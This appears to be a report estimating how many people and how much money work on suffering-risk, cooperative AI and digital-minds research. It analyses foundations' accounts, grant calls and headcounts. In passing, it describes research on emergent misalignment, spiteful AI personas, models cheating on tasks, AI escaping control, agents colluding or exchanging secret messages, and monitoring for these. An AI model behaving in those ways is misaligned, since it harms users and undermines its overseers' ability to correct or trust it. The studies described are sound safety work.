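All of these figures use a narrow definition. For example, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), Taylor moved to Forethought, a research organization, where s-risks would no longer be her main focus, but she intended to keep looking for ways to contribute. A count of s-risk researchers would no longer include her, though some of her later work may reduce s-risks.

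Research on malevolent leaders is harder to classify. A cruel dictator with advanced technology is an obvious source of what 80,000 Hours calls agential s-risks, which are caused deliberately, so research on keeping such people out of power could be among the most direct ways to reduce s-risks. But most people who study dictatorship want to prevent repression and war, and have no particular interest in suffering on an astronomical scale. Hilton similarly distinguishes a permanent totalitarian state, which could be worse than extinction, from the even worse outcomes that s-risk researchers often worry about.

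The 80,000 Hours archive of articles and podcasts illustrates the overlap. In November 2026 it had 11 items under s-risks, 17 under AI-enabled power grabs and 23 under totalitarianism. The s-risk items included a September 2026 podcast on whether AI will take power or humans will use it to take power first. If everyone working on that question counted as an s-risk researcher, the total could easily exceed 50.

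Studies of AI personality traits cause a similar problem, because the same experiments appear both within suffering-risk research and outside it. CLR's empirical team studies how AI models acquire malicious personas. It helped write the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior can become malicious much more generally. The team has also tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other settings. A spiteful AI system would accept a loss to hurt a rival, which could turn an ordinary conflict into deliberate cruelty.

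CLR does this work because of s-risks, so it clearly counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have followed up on emergent misalignment, mostly because they want models that behave well. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that bad behavior doesn't spread, and Anthropic independently found that it helps with models that cheat on their tasks. A wide definition of suffering-risk research would include these teams, which may have far more researchers and computing power than CLR. Even the money for CLR's own experiments is hard to classify, because the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for part of the research on spite.

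A keyword search for "s-risk" would not settle these cases, because it could miss the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the largest organization in the field. On its *About us* page, CLR describes its mission as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, especially harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, without using the term "s-risk".

CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements is much easier to classify, because the group's interest in the subject comes directly from the worry about catastrophic conflict. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been, even if the bargaining fails. For example, two systems might agree in advance that any threats will target something harmless instead of either side's actual goals. CLR has begun drafting policies that would encourage future systems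 to use such methods, and plans to propose these policies to AI companies.

Ordinary alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, matters most for the total because so many people do it. It plausibly reduces some s-risks. A system that escapes human control might fight other systems or have cruel aims, and successful alignment would prevent that. But alignment could make other s-risks more likely. A sadistic ruler would benefit from an AI system that reliably follows orders. An almost aligned system might care enough about conscious beings to create vast numbers of them, then treat them terribly because of a small error in its goals. A system with no interest in conscious beings would have less reason to create any.

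The net effect also depends on what would happen otherwise. AI companies need their products to follow instructions, so they would do a lot of alignment work even if every researcher who worries about catastrophe left the field. An additional researcher may therefore have more effect on what kind of alignment companies achieve than on whether they achieve it. Work on keeping spite out of AI systems probably reduces s-risks, but it is hard to tell whether work on making systems more obedient in general does.

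Writing for 80,000 Hours, Hilton said that only some of the AI work the organization recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks, such as research on how AI systems interact and on making sure that design mistakes don't have extremely bad results. McAleese counted 620 technical FTEs in AI safety, so if even a tenth of their work qualified, it would add 62 FTEs to the total, more than Hilton's upper limit for the whole s-risk field.

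## Estimates for cooperative AI research

Research explicitly on cooperative AI cost roughly $2 million to $6 million in 2024. Adding a $10 million funding call from 2026, related university research and a British government program gives a much broader estimate of $25 million to $59 million a year. The narrow estimate is more reliable because much of the money passes through one charity with audited accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), while the broad one depends on several guesses about how much academic work to include.

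### The foundation's money

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) makes research grants, trains young researchers and does some research of its own. According to its website, it started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) mentions £8.95 million over four years from Polaris Ventures, Macroscopic's former name, and its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) mentions $11.4 million over four years from Macroscopic. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since £8.95 million was worth about $11.4 million at the time. It is probably also part of the original $15 million, in which case the total is $15 million rather than the almost $38 million that the three figures add up to.

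The accounts give a much better idea of what CAIF does in a year:

| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training grants | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £750,096 |
| PhD fellowships | £0 | £0 | £278,142 |
| Staff | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Events | £1,622 | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Other costs | £35,940 | £219,894 | £72,173 |
| **Total in the accounts** | **£91,509** | **£2,345,257** | **£1,731,887** |
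| Cash paid out (approximate) | £0.1M | £0.8M | £2.0M |

At $1.26 to the pound, the totals are $3.0 million for 2023 and $2.2 million for 2024. The apparent decline of about a quarter comes from an accounting rule. CAIF records the full amount of a grant in the year it makes the offer, even if the project runs for three years. Many of the grants it offered in 2023 paid for work in 2024 and 2025.

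The last row of the table corrects for this using the cash flow statements. In 2023 CAIF received about £4.2 million, including £2.2 million that it had already counted as income in 2022. Its bank balance rose by £3.4 million, so it must have paid out around £0.8 million. The same calculation gives about £2.0 million ($2.5 million) for 2024. Actual spending therefore more than doubled in 2024, although the official total fell.

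The "other costs" also include exchange-rate gains and losses, which are unrelated to activity. CAIF gets much of its money in dollars but reports in pounds, and it lost £75,637 on exchange rates in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024.

Research and training grants fell from 77% of CAIF's spending in 2023 to 43% in 2024, while staff costs more than doubled and CAIF started its fellowships. Its events included a summer school in California for 46 people, mostly students near the start of a PhD, and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists £750,100 in grants to institutions for 2024. That figure excludes the fellowships because they go to individuals, so it understates what CAIF gave to researchers by more than a quarter.

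The register's figures end with 2024, but CAIF has grown since then. It had six employees on average in 2024, at about £64,000 each. By November 2026 its website listed nine, and in September it had announced its first chief executive, a job advertised at £90,000 to £140,000. Nine staff at the 2024 average and a chief executive at the advertised salary would cost around £0.7 million a year.

It is less clear who will pay for this. Macroscopic provided all of CAIF's grant income in 2023 and 2024. If the four-year commitment began in 2022, when CAIF's first large payment appears in the accounts, it ended in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) lists "building a diversified funding base" among the new chief executive's duties.

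### What the grants paid for

CAIF publishes the recipient, amount and years of its grants, so they can be checked against the accounts. One list has 12 grants, beginning with $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). A later list adds five and mentions four more that CAIF had not yet published (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The 17 grants with known amounts total about $3.7 million.

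Most of the 2023 grants match between the accounts and the list. The accounts record £392,695 for Stanford, which equals the $500,000 on the list at about $1.273 to the pound. The two Harvard projects and a project that the University of Washington shared with Berkeley also match at that rate. For Cornell, the accounts record £194,277, or about $247,000, but the list has exactly half that, $123,682. The list may show only one of two equal installments.

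The list dates Conitzer's grant 2021–2025, but the accounts record £308,855 (about $393,000) for Carnegie Mellon in 2023, which is probably most of the same grant. An estimate based on the starting year would put the money in 2021, two years before it appeared in the accounts.

The projects vary a lot. Researchers at the University of Washington are studying whether self-interested AI agents develop norms for sharing a limited resource, and what role communication plays. A team at the University of Michigan is developing standard ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is. Uppsala University received money to measure coercive capabilities, which could help an AI system make threats but also credible promises. CAIF also gave £74,344 to the Center on Long-Term Risk for its research on spite. This grant could also count as suffering-risk funding.

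In 2024 CAIF had more money for research than it managed to give away. It planned to commit up to £1.57 million if it received enough good proposals. It got just over 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives the same figure. Two more projects, for about £170,000, were still under revision. CAIF finished the year with £2.72 million in reserves, although its policy required only about £150,000.

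This weakens the argument from neglectedness, because an extra £1 million for CAIF in 2024 would probably have gone into its reserves. Either there were few good proposals or CAIF was bad at attracting and recognizing them. CAIF seems to have suspected some of both, because it made its guidelines more specific, added a track for early-career researchers and started asking only the best applicants for full proposals. In 2023, by contrast, it committed well over its target.

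Student interest has grown. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and judged 30% of them relevant and of high quality. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (CAIF, 2026) reports 240 applications for the next round and describes this as a 35% increase. Going from 150 to 240 is a 60% increase, so CAIF must have counted the first round in two different ways.

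### How many people work on it

The 2025 edition of the *Shallow Review* has two headings that closely match cooperative AI. Its rough estimates are that 10 FTEs work on theory for aligning multiple AIs, mostly by using game theory to predict how AI agents will behave toward each other, and that another 10–15 work on tools, such as environments for testing groups of agents and methods for auditing them.

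Adding the two gives 20–25, but many of the same names appear under both, including Conitzer and CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond. The sum is right if the reviewers divided each person's time between theory and tools, but the real total could be as low as 10–15 if they counted the same people in full under each. It's unclear from the review which they did, so 10–25 is the safest estimate.

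The review's multi-agent section has four more headings, with 20–40 FTEs between them. Most of this work is about whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree, or how AI should fit into human institutions. A narrow count should leave it out, although CAIF has funded at least one project of this kind, at Harvard, on combining several people's preferences into one policy for an AI system.

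The 2024 edition of the *Shallow Review* gave a rough estimate of 1–10 FTEs for Conitzer's lab alone. McAleese's count of 8 a year later falls within that range, but is more useful because the range would fit almost any small university lab. The lab's $500,000 from CAIF over four or five years comes to $100,000–$125,000 a year, enough for about one researcher, so a count based on CAIF's grants would miss most of the lab. Eight people would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million a year, so most of the lab's money has to come from elsewhere.

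CAIF's support staff and students belong in the total too. Leaving out Hammond, CAIF has eight other staff. It chose 16 fellows in its first round and 14 in the next, though only eight of the first 16 received full funding. The accounts imply about £35,000 for each of those eight. The other eight got smaller benefits and may have studied the same subjects without CAIF. That gives

low estimate: 10 researchers + 8 staff = 18 FTEs

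high estimate: 25 researchers + 8 staff + 30 fellows = 63 FTEs

The low estimate in dollars is CAIF's total for 2024, about $2 million. The high estimate of about $6 million adds $5 million for 25 researchers at $200,000 each to $1.2 million for CAIF's fellowships, staff, events and other costs. Cooperative AI therefore received 0.4% to 1.1% as much money as the large funders gave to AI safety in 2025. Its 1.0% share of the staff in McAleese's tables is near the top of that range.

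### The $10 million call

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on interacting AI agents, more than CAIF had awarded in total until then. The call, announced in CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), also had support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for a pilot study or focused investigation, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious work. If every grant were the maximum size, the full $10 million would pay for 10 large projects or 33 small ones.

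The partners have not said how they will share the cost. According to the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a "specific party or parties" will pay for each winning project. Schmidt Sciences runs the application process but may not be paying for most of the research. CAIF's share could be large, small or nothing, so it would be a mistake to add the full $10 million to its budget.

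Since projects last one or two years, the call will add $5 million to $10 million a year if the partners award all the money. Schmidt Sciences normally funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and researchers get the next gift only if the work is going well, so some of the second-year money may never be paid.

Even the lower figure is large compared with CAIF's own grants. CAIF awarded $2.3 million in research and training grants in 2023 and $0.9 million in 2024. Because these totals count each grant in full when it was offered, the fair comparison is with the whole $10 million, which is more than four times the 2023 amount and more than ten times the 2024 amount. The $10 million is also nearly three times the value of all 17 grants on CAIF's lists.

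This research is about what happens when many AI agents belonging to different people or companies interact. They might, for example, collude on prices or pass on an attack that spreads through the whole network. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that researchers lack the tools to predict and monitor such effects, since most safety tests cover one model at a time.

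The call has four parts. The first is for realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces where many agents trade over long periods, because results from the other three parts are hard to compare without them. The second covers the science of agent networks, including how a group can develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. The third covers the systems agents need to trust each other. For example, agents are easy to copy, so a reputation system designed for people may not work for them. The fourth covers oversight, including detecting secret messages between agents and tracing a failure to the agent that caused it.

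Much of the work CAIF has funded would not qualify under the research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The agenda excludes AI that helps people cooperate, which rules out CAIF's Harvard project on negotiations in humanitarian crises. It also excludes simple games unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents. That would probably rule out the University of Bonn's work on large public goods games, in which each player gains by contributing less than the others. Training a single agent to be more cooperative doesn't qualify either if the researchers test it only alone or in pairs.

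Because of these exclusions, the call differs from other cooperative AI funding in what it supports as well as in size. A researcher who works on the mathematics of bargaining may benefit little from the $10 million, while a computer security expert with no knowledge of cooperative AI could win $1 million.

The application deadline was August 8, and the partners expected to choose winners in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced no awards on its blog by October 26. On November 24, its website listed the call as closed and showed no winners, so the call doesn't yet add to spending or the number of researchers.

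### Adding related work

Far more people study interacting agents than work on cooperative AI by name. Academic computer scientists have trained groups of AI agents for decades, and game theorists have studied cooperation for even longer. Including all of them would be absurd, since it would bring in warehouse robots and research on auctions. Three rules keep the total closer to the questions that cooperative AI researchers ask:

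- Multi-agent learning counts if the agents have partly conflicting goals, or have to work with partners they were not trained with. A fleet of robots that one company trains to move boxes doesn't count.
- Game theory counts if the players are AI systems and this makes a difference to the result, for example because they can read each other's code. General work on markets or voting doesn't count.
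- A government program counts if its main purpose is to make interactions between different owners' AI agents safe or trustworthy. General programs on AI safety don't count, even if some of their projects would.

Nobody seems to have counted the academics who meet the first two rules, but CAIF's grant lists allow a rough guess. The lists include 13 university research groups besides Conitzer's. If each has eight people, like Conitzer's lab, and they spend half their time on qualifying work, that makes 52 FTEs (13 × 8 × ½). At $100,000 per FTE, a reasonable rate for groups with many PhD students, this work costs about $5 million a year.

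This is probably too low, because many groups never applied to CAIF or didn't win a grant. Another estimate can be made from the 350 applications from 2024. If 30% were relevant and high quality, the same share as for the fellowships, and each came from a different team with two FTEs, that would be 210 FTEs and $21 million a year. Some teams surely applied more than once, but there must also be many that didn't apply.

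Participation in CAIF's contests suggests that a few hundred people is at least the right order of magnitude. In 2024, CAIF invited researchers to build language-model agents that could cooperate in text-based worlds, and 197 people took part. Its 2023 contest, in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated environments, drew 117 teams. But entering a contest may take only a few weeks, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many FTEs work in the field.

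ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is by far the largest government program that clearly meets the rule, with a budget of nearly £50 million (about $66 million). It aims to let AI agents negotiate and make agreements securely on people's behalf. Part of the money will fund a physical test site in Britain, where agents will run businesses in a small economy and teams will compete for prizes worth millions of pounds.

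In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) planned to fund 4 to 6 teams that build open-source tools, along with 3 research centers and 4 to 12 other teams doing fundamental research. Each grant is worth £100,000 to £3 million, lasts 3 to 18 months and may be renewed. The program cannot give every recipient the maximum, because 21 grants of £3 million would cost £63 million, which is more than its budget. ARIA was still accepting applications in October 2026, so the whole budget will not be spent for some time. Spread over three to five years, it would be $13 million to $22 million a year.

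The table combines these figures. It converts the funding from the call and *Scaling Trust* into a headcount at $200,000 per person, and assumes that the partners award the full $10 million.

| | Money per year | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cooperative AI work | $2–6M | 18–63 |
| The $10 million call | $5–10M | 25–50 |
| Other university groups | $5–21M | 52–210 |
| *Scaling Trust* | $13–22M | 65–110 |
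| **Wide total** | **$25–59M** | **160–433** |

The wide estimate is about ten times the narrow one, and *Scaling Trust* alone accounts for between a third and a half of it. Including the program is debatable. Its work on contracts and negotiation between agents is close to what CAIF funds, but ARIA also wants agents to be commercially useful, and some of the research is closer to cryptography than to AI safety. Without *Scaling Trust*, the wide estimate falls to between $12 million and $37 million.

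Some double counting remains. ARIA is a partner in the $10 million call and may pay its share from the same budget, and university groups will presumably win many of the awards. The total also leaves out company staff who work on multi-agent safety, which lowers it.

Other funders support this kind of research without publishing a separate amount for it. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on new technologies, has a grant area for safe multi-agent scenarios and names CAIF among its past projects. The AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, has "over $10 million", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This fund resembles the 2026 call, and Schmidt Sciences contributed to both, but the older fund covers AI safety in general, so only its individual multi-agent projects would belong in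 the table.

Only the narrow estimate should be compared with the $566 million from large AI safety funders, because that figure excludes government programs and most of the university research added here.

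## Estimates for digital-minds research

Roughly 20 to 50 people worked full time on digital minds outside the AI companies in 2026, at a cost of about $3 million to $10 million. There is less evidence for these ranges than for those of the other two agendas. The main funders haven't published totals for their awards, and much of the work happens inside universities and larger nonprofits that don't report it separately.

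### The published guesses

The oldest estimate comes from *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, Cody Fenwick's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. In 2024 the organization knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the issue and of little dedicated funding. The profile dates the headcount to early 2024 in one passage and to mid-2024 in another. In September 2024, Fenwick wrote in *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* that the lack of a full field was one reason 80,000 Hours did not rank the issue among its top problems.

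The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few dozen people includes only those who focused on "the most impactful questions", so it depends on which questions 80,000 Hours considers important. It is also a headcount, so people who worked mainly on digital minds count the same as those who combined the subject with AI policy or catastrophic risk.

In May 2025, Zach Freitas-Groff wrote in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) that only a few dozen people worked full time on questions about digital minds. Freitas-Groff manages grants in this area at Longview Philanthropy and sees many of the field's funding applications.

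In a January 2026 essay, Birnbaum guessed that the field had fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding "in the low millions". Birnbaum had medium confidence in the essay as a whole, which listed the number of people in the field as an open question.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Birnbaum thought that about as many people worked on digital minds as on insect welfare. Birnbaum had heard that insect welfare had 10 to 15 full-timers, but did not know how accurate that figure was. If both the comparison and the figure are right, the digital-minds field had well under 50 people.

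The three estimates agree, but they may not be independent. People in such a small field read each other's work, and Birnbaum recommends the 80,000 Hours profile to readers. The estimates are also worded so loosely that the field could have doubled, from 24 people in 2024 to 48 in 2026, without contradicting any of them.

Some growth is likely. Birnbaum had the impression that attention and funding were rising, and *Digital Minds in 2025*, The Digital Minds Newsletter's review of the year, describes digital minds as a niche topic that more researchers, AI developers and donors had begun to take seriously.

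### Checking the people against the money

Birnbaum's guesses of 40 people and funding in the "low millions" seem hard to reconcile at first. At $100,000 to $200,000 each, 40 people would cost $4 million to $8 million a year, which is more than most people mean by "low millions". Funding of $3 million would provide only $75,000 per person, including benefits, travel and office space.

The most likely explanation is that the headcount includes people whose employers would pay them anyway. A philosophy professor who writes about AI consciousness may not need a grant, and AI companies pay their own welfare researchers. If 20 of the 40 people are paid this way, the other 20 would cost $2 million to $4 million, which fits the guess. The time of all 40 would still be worth $4 million to $8 million, with about half of it not covered by dedicated funding.

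Alternatively, the headcount may be too high. At $150,000 per person, $3 million pays for 20 people, which is closer to the figure for insect welfare.

### The specialist organizations

Eleos AI, the nonprofit that evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's models, started in 2024. It had $762,250 in revenue and $299,995 in expenses that year, according to Siviq, a website that summarizes nonprofits' tax returns.

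The 2024 figures are a poor guide to what Eleos costs now. Eleos' *Research Scientist* advertisement from June 2026 offered an annual salary of $201,634 to $428,982, depending on seniority. Adding 30% for payroll taxes and benefits gives $262,000 to $558,000 per researcher, before offices or computing power. A hire in the middle of the range would cost about $410,000 a year, more than Eleos spent in all of 2024.

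These salaries cast doubt on any estimate that assumes $100,000 to $200,000 per person. A field of 40 researchers, all paid at the bottom of Eleos's scale, would cost over $10 million. Eleos needs people who can run machine-learning experiments and wants them in Berkeley, where AI companies compete for the same candidates. Philosophers and survey researchers at universities cost much less.

A company profile next to the advertisement lists four employees at Eleos AI Research. Eleos was hiring scientists at the time, and its *Head of Operations* advertisement offered $183,696 to $277,000 for someone to run its finances and administration. Two new scientists and a head of operations would bring the staff to seven. Four people at $200,000 each, plus 30%, would cost about $1.0 million a year. Seven people at the same salary, with McAleese's overhead factor of 2, would cost $2.8 million.

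Other people work for Eleos without being on its staff. An outside firm handles much of its finance, personnel administration and compliance. MATS, a program that pairs trainees with mentors, advertises in its listing *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* for fellows who could organize events for Eleos, such as a workshop on law and AI welfare.

Rethink Priorities, a larger research nonprofit, has a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. This covers global health and development, animal welfare, surveys and "worldview investigations", which include its work on AI and digital minds. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Rethink Priorities had launched an AI Cognition Initiative and that its worldview team had developed a Digital Consciousness Model.

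Counting all of Rethink Priorities' $7.5 million would make the organization look bigger than the rest of the field combined. If its four areas were the same size, worldview investigations, one of the four, would cost about $1.9 million. Digital minds might take between a third and nearly all of that, or $0.6 million to $1.9 million, which would pay for three to nine people at $200,000 each.

Two other established groups are harder to estimate. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy works on animals as well as AI, and its costs are part of the university's accounts. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, studies how the public thinks about digital minds. Two to five FTEs on AI at each group is only a guess, but it is in proportion to the size of Eleos.

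Most of the newer activity is training and events. There is now a Cambridge Digital Minds Fellowship and a Neuromatch AI Sentience Scholars program, and several AI safety programs, including MATS, have supported individual projects on the subject. Participants in these programs often stay for only a few months, so counting all of them as researchers would greatly overstate the field's size.

### The calls for proposals

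In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium. The Digital Minds Newsletter calls it the first large-scale funding call specifically for this field. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers, money for applied projects and, through Longview's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, stipends for people moving into the field. The funders didn't announce a total budget, and they don't seem to have published the number or value of their awards since.

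Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered researchers one or two years of funding, at $55,000 to $100,000 a year if paid through a university or $80,000 to $125,000 if paid directly. In 2026 Longview raised both upper limits by 20%, to $120,000 and $150,000.

University fellows also get benefits and a research budget of 10% of their salary. If benefits cost another 30% of salary, a fellow in the 2026 round costs about $77,000 to $168,000 a year, not counting computing power. A million dollars would pay for 6 to 13 of these fellows for a year, or two to four researchers at Eleos.

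The only published amount connected with the 2025 round is for proposals that the consortium did not fund. According to Longview's description of its Digital Sentience Fund, reproduced on the grant-search site Granted AI, the round left about $2.5 million in "vetted, shovel-ready, unfunded opportunities". Longview hoped to raise this money, so it doesn't belong in a total of past spending, but the amount suggests that the round was substantial. If the three funders awarded at least that much, their grants would make up a large part of Birnbaum's "low millions".

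The leftover proposals also matter for the argument from neglectedness. Longview had more good proposals on digital minds than it could fund, and could have spent another $1 million on them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, had money left in 2024 after funding the proposals it wanted to support. Longview still describes talent as the field's top bottleneck, both on the fund's page and in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for applied work. This is compatible with a shortage of money, because some of the unfunded proposals were for career changes and training programs, where money brings more people into the field.

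Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for 2026 closed on July 24. Longview expected typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and again did not announce a total. A $2 million grant would be nearly seven times what Eleos spent in 2024, so two or three of them could noticeably enlarge the field.

The same three funders may not have paid for this round. The 2026 call lists no co-funder, and The Navigation Fund has transferred its work on digital sentience to the Astera Institute, a research organization. Manifund's table may already include some of the same grants in its totals for Longview and Macroscopic, so adding these calls to those totals could count grants twice.

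The range of eligible work has widened too. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) reported more interest than the year before in how society should respond to AI systems that have or appear to have moral status, and a new interest in how religious communities will approach the question. A theologian who has thought about machine souls for years could therefore be counted as new to the field after winning a grant in 2026, without having changed subject.

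### Does the 2026 guess still hold?

The table gives an estimate for 2026 based on the recipients of funding. The last row allows for 10 to 20 FTEs among grant-funded fellows and small new groups, assuming each costs as much as a Longview fellow.

| | FTEs | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | 4–7 | $1.0–2.8M | Staff listing and advertised salaries |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds | 3–9 | $0.6–1.9M | Guessed share of its core budget |
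| NYU center and Sentience Institute, AI work | 4–10 | $0.4–2.0M | Guess, at $100,000–$200,000 per FTE |
| Fellows and newer groups | 10–20 | $0.8–3.4M | Guess, at the cost of a Longview fellow |
| **Total** | **21–46** | **$2.8–10.1M** | |

Only the first two rows start from published figures, and the other two contain about two-thirds of the people. The total is mainly useful for showing what would have to be true for Birnbaum's guess to be badly wrong. For example, the field could have 100 full-time workers only if the true number for the last row were at least three times the estimate, or if there were many full-time researchers in companies or on ordinary university salaries.

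Birnbaum's limit of 50 is therefore still plausible, but the field may be close to it. The funding guess of "low millions" is now less plausible, since it fits only the lower part of the range and Eleos's salaries alone could push the total above it. The full effect of Longview's 2026 round will come later, since some fellows may not start until 2027.

Estimated funding for digital-minds research is 0.5% to 1.8% of the $566 million that large funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The estimated staff is 2% to 4% of the 1,100 FTEs in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*.

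One large donor could make these figures obsolete. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, appeared open to funding work on digital minds. If 1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient planned to give in 2026 went to this work, it would match the top of the range for the whole field.

### Where consciousness science begins

The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on a neuroscience program, led by Doris Tsao, to study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behavior. That is about $60 million a year, at least six times the estimate for all digital-minds research. Counting the program as digital-minds research would make that agenda the best funded of the three, ahead of even the widest estimate for cooperative AI.

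There is a reasonable argument for including some brain research on consciousness. Researchers can assess whether an AI system is conscious by checking it for the properties that theories of consciousness emphasize. For example, global workspace theory holds that a mind is conscious when its specialized parts share information through a common "workspace", so researchers can look for a similar structure in an AI model. A team of 19 authors used this approach in 2023. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the relevant properties. As 80,000 Hours points out, such an assessment is only as good as the theories behind it, and experts disagree about those. Brain research that ruled out some of the theories could therefore help the field more than another philosophy paper about AI systems.

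But this benefit is uncertain. According to some biological theories, consciousness depends on processes that computer hardware can't replicate, and a better understanding of the brain might not show whether those theories are right.

A narrow count can include only work that would change or stop if everyone agreed that machines could never be conscious. Most experiments on human perception would go ahead unchanged, and Astera's neuroscience probably would too, so neither counts. Skeptical work on AI does count, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth's essay on why conscious AI is unlikely, because nobody would argue against machine consciousness if the question were closed.

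The test works better for projects than for institutions. Parrack's guide to the field, *Digital Minds*, lists academic centers such as the Graziano Lab at Princeton and the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience at University College London. These are sensible places for a student to look for a supervisor, but counting everyone who works there would add far more non-specialists than specialists. Consciousness science is large by comparison. A survey at one of its conferences drew replies from 166 people, more than three times Birnbaum's limit for the whole digital-minds field.

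Counts based on funder data are especially prone to this error because of Astera. Since taking over The Navigation Fund's work on digital sentience, Astera has had a narrow program that clearly belongs in the total alongside a far larger one that mostly doesn't.

### Opinion surveys and legal work

Surveys about AI sentience easily pass the test. In one 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, about 18% of American respondents thought that current AI systems were sentient. Of the 76% who considered AI sentience possible or weren't sure, 81% (about 62% of all respondents) expected the welfare of AI systems to become an important social issue within 20 years. Such results help researchers anticipate how people will treat AI systems, which is part of the agenda, though they don't show whether any AI system is conscious.

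One survey can serve several purposes, which makes it hard to decide what to count. Justin Bullock and colleagues used data from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey to study how trust and perceptions of risk affect support for AI regulation. At least part of the cost of collecting the data belongs to digital-minds research, but the regulation study doesn't, because people would want to know about support for regulation whether or not they were interested in digital minds. For the same reason, general polls about AI with no questions about its moral status don't count as digital-minds research.

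Legal research is even harder to divide. If an AI agent makes thousands of copies of itself and one of them defrauds a customer, a court might have to decide whether the copies are one agent or many, and who is liable. Researchers who worry about AI welfare face a similar question about whether any interests would belong to the underlying model, to each running copy or to the character the model plays. Parrack's guide includes a 2026 paper on counting AIs for liability purposes alongside work on the welfare question. Under the test, a narrow count excludes the liability research, however useful it may be, but includes a study of whether AI systems should have legal rights for their own sake.

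A narrow count of digital-minds research would include work on legal personhood for AI only if it aims to protect beings that could suffer. A lawyer might instead propose a limited form of personhood so that AI agents can sign contracts or pay damages, just as companies are legal persons although nobody thinks they have feelings. The draft laws could be nearly identical in both cases.

Very few people seem to work on these legal and political questions full time. *Digital minds governance*, a study of what society should do while AI consciousness remains uncertain, concludes that the subject "barely exists as a field". The study draws on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, but most of them presumably have other jobs.

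The same is true of the roughly 150 people at the Eleos conference in November 2025. Birnbaum, for example, went largely to find out how others were thinking about the subject. Earlier that year, Eleos held a workshop for about 30 people whom the Newsletter describes as key thinkers in the field, a number much closer to the estimates of full-time staff. If the conference attendees spent an average of one day a week on digital minds, they would add up to 30 FTEs. At two days a week, the total would be 60, which is above Birnbaum's limit.

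## Work that fits more than one category

Some projects belong to more than one of the three agendas, so the totals depend on how an estimator sorts them. An estimator can sort by motive (why a funder pays for the work or why researchers do it), content (what the researchers study) or host (the organization they work for). These methods usually give the same answer, but they differ for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University and a 2026 study of how AI models treat one another.

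### Motive, content and host

CLR's staff choose their projects to prevent the worst outcomes, which makes it a suffering-risk organization by motive, but much of its work fits other categories by topic. Its research on spite and on safer ways for AI systems to bargain is cooperative AI, and its research on malicious personas is close to ordinary alignment. Sorting researchers by organization puts all nine staff under suffering risks if the list has that category. McAleese's tables don't have one, so they list CLR as a non-technical research group, although its empirical team trains and tests AI models.

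Researchers can also change host organizations while working on much the same subject. Emery Cooper used game theory and machine learning at CLR to study how agents interact, then moved to Conitzer's lab, according to a description of CLR's fund on Granted AI. Counting by host moves Cooper from suffering risks to cooperative AI, although counting by content would probably have put Cooper under cooperative AI from the start.

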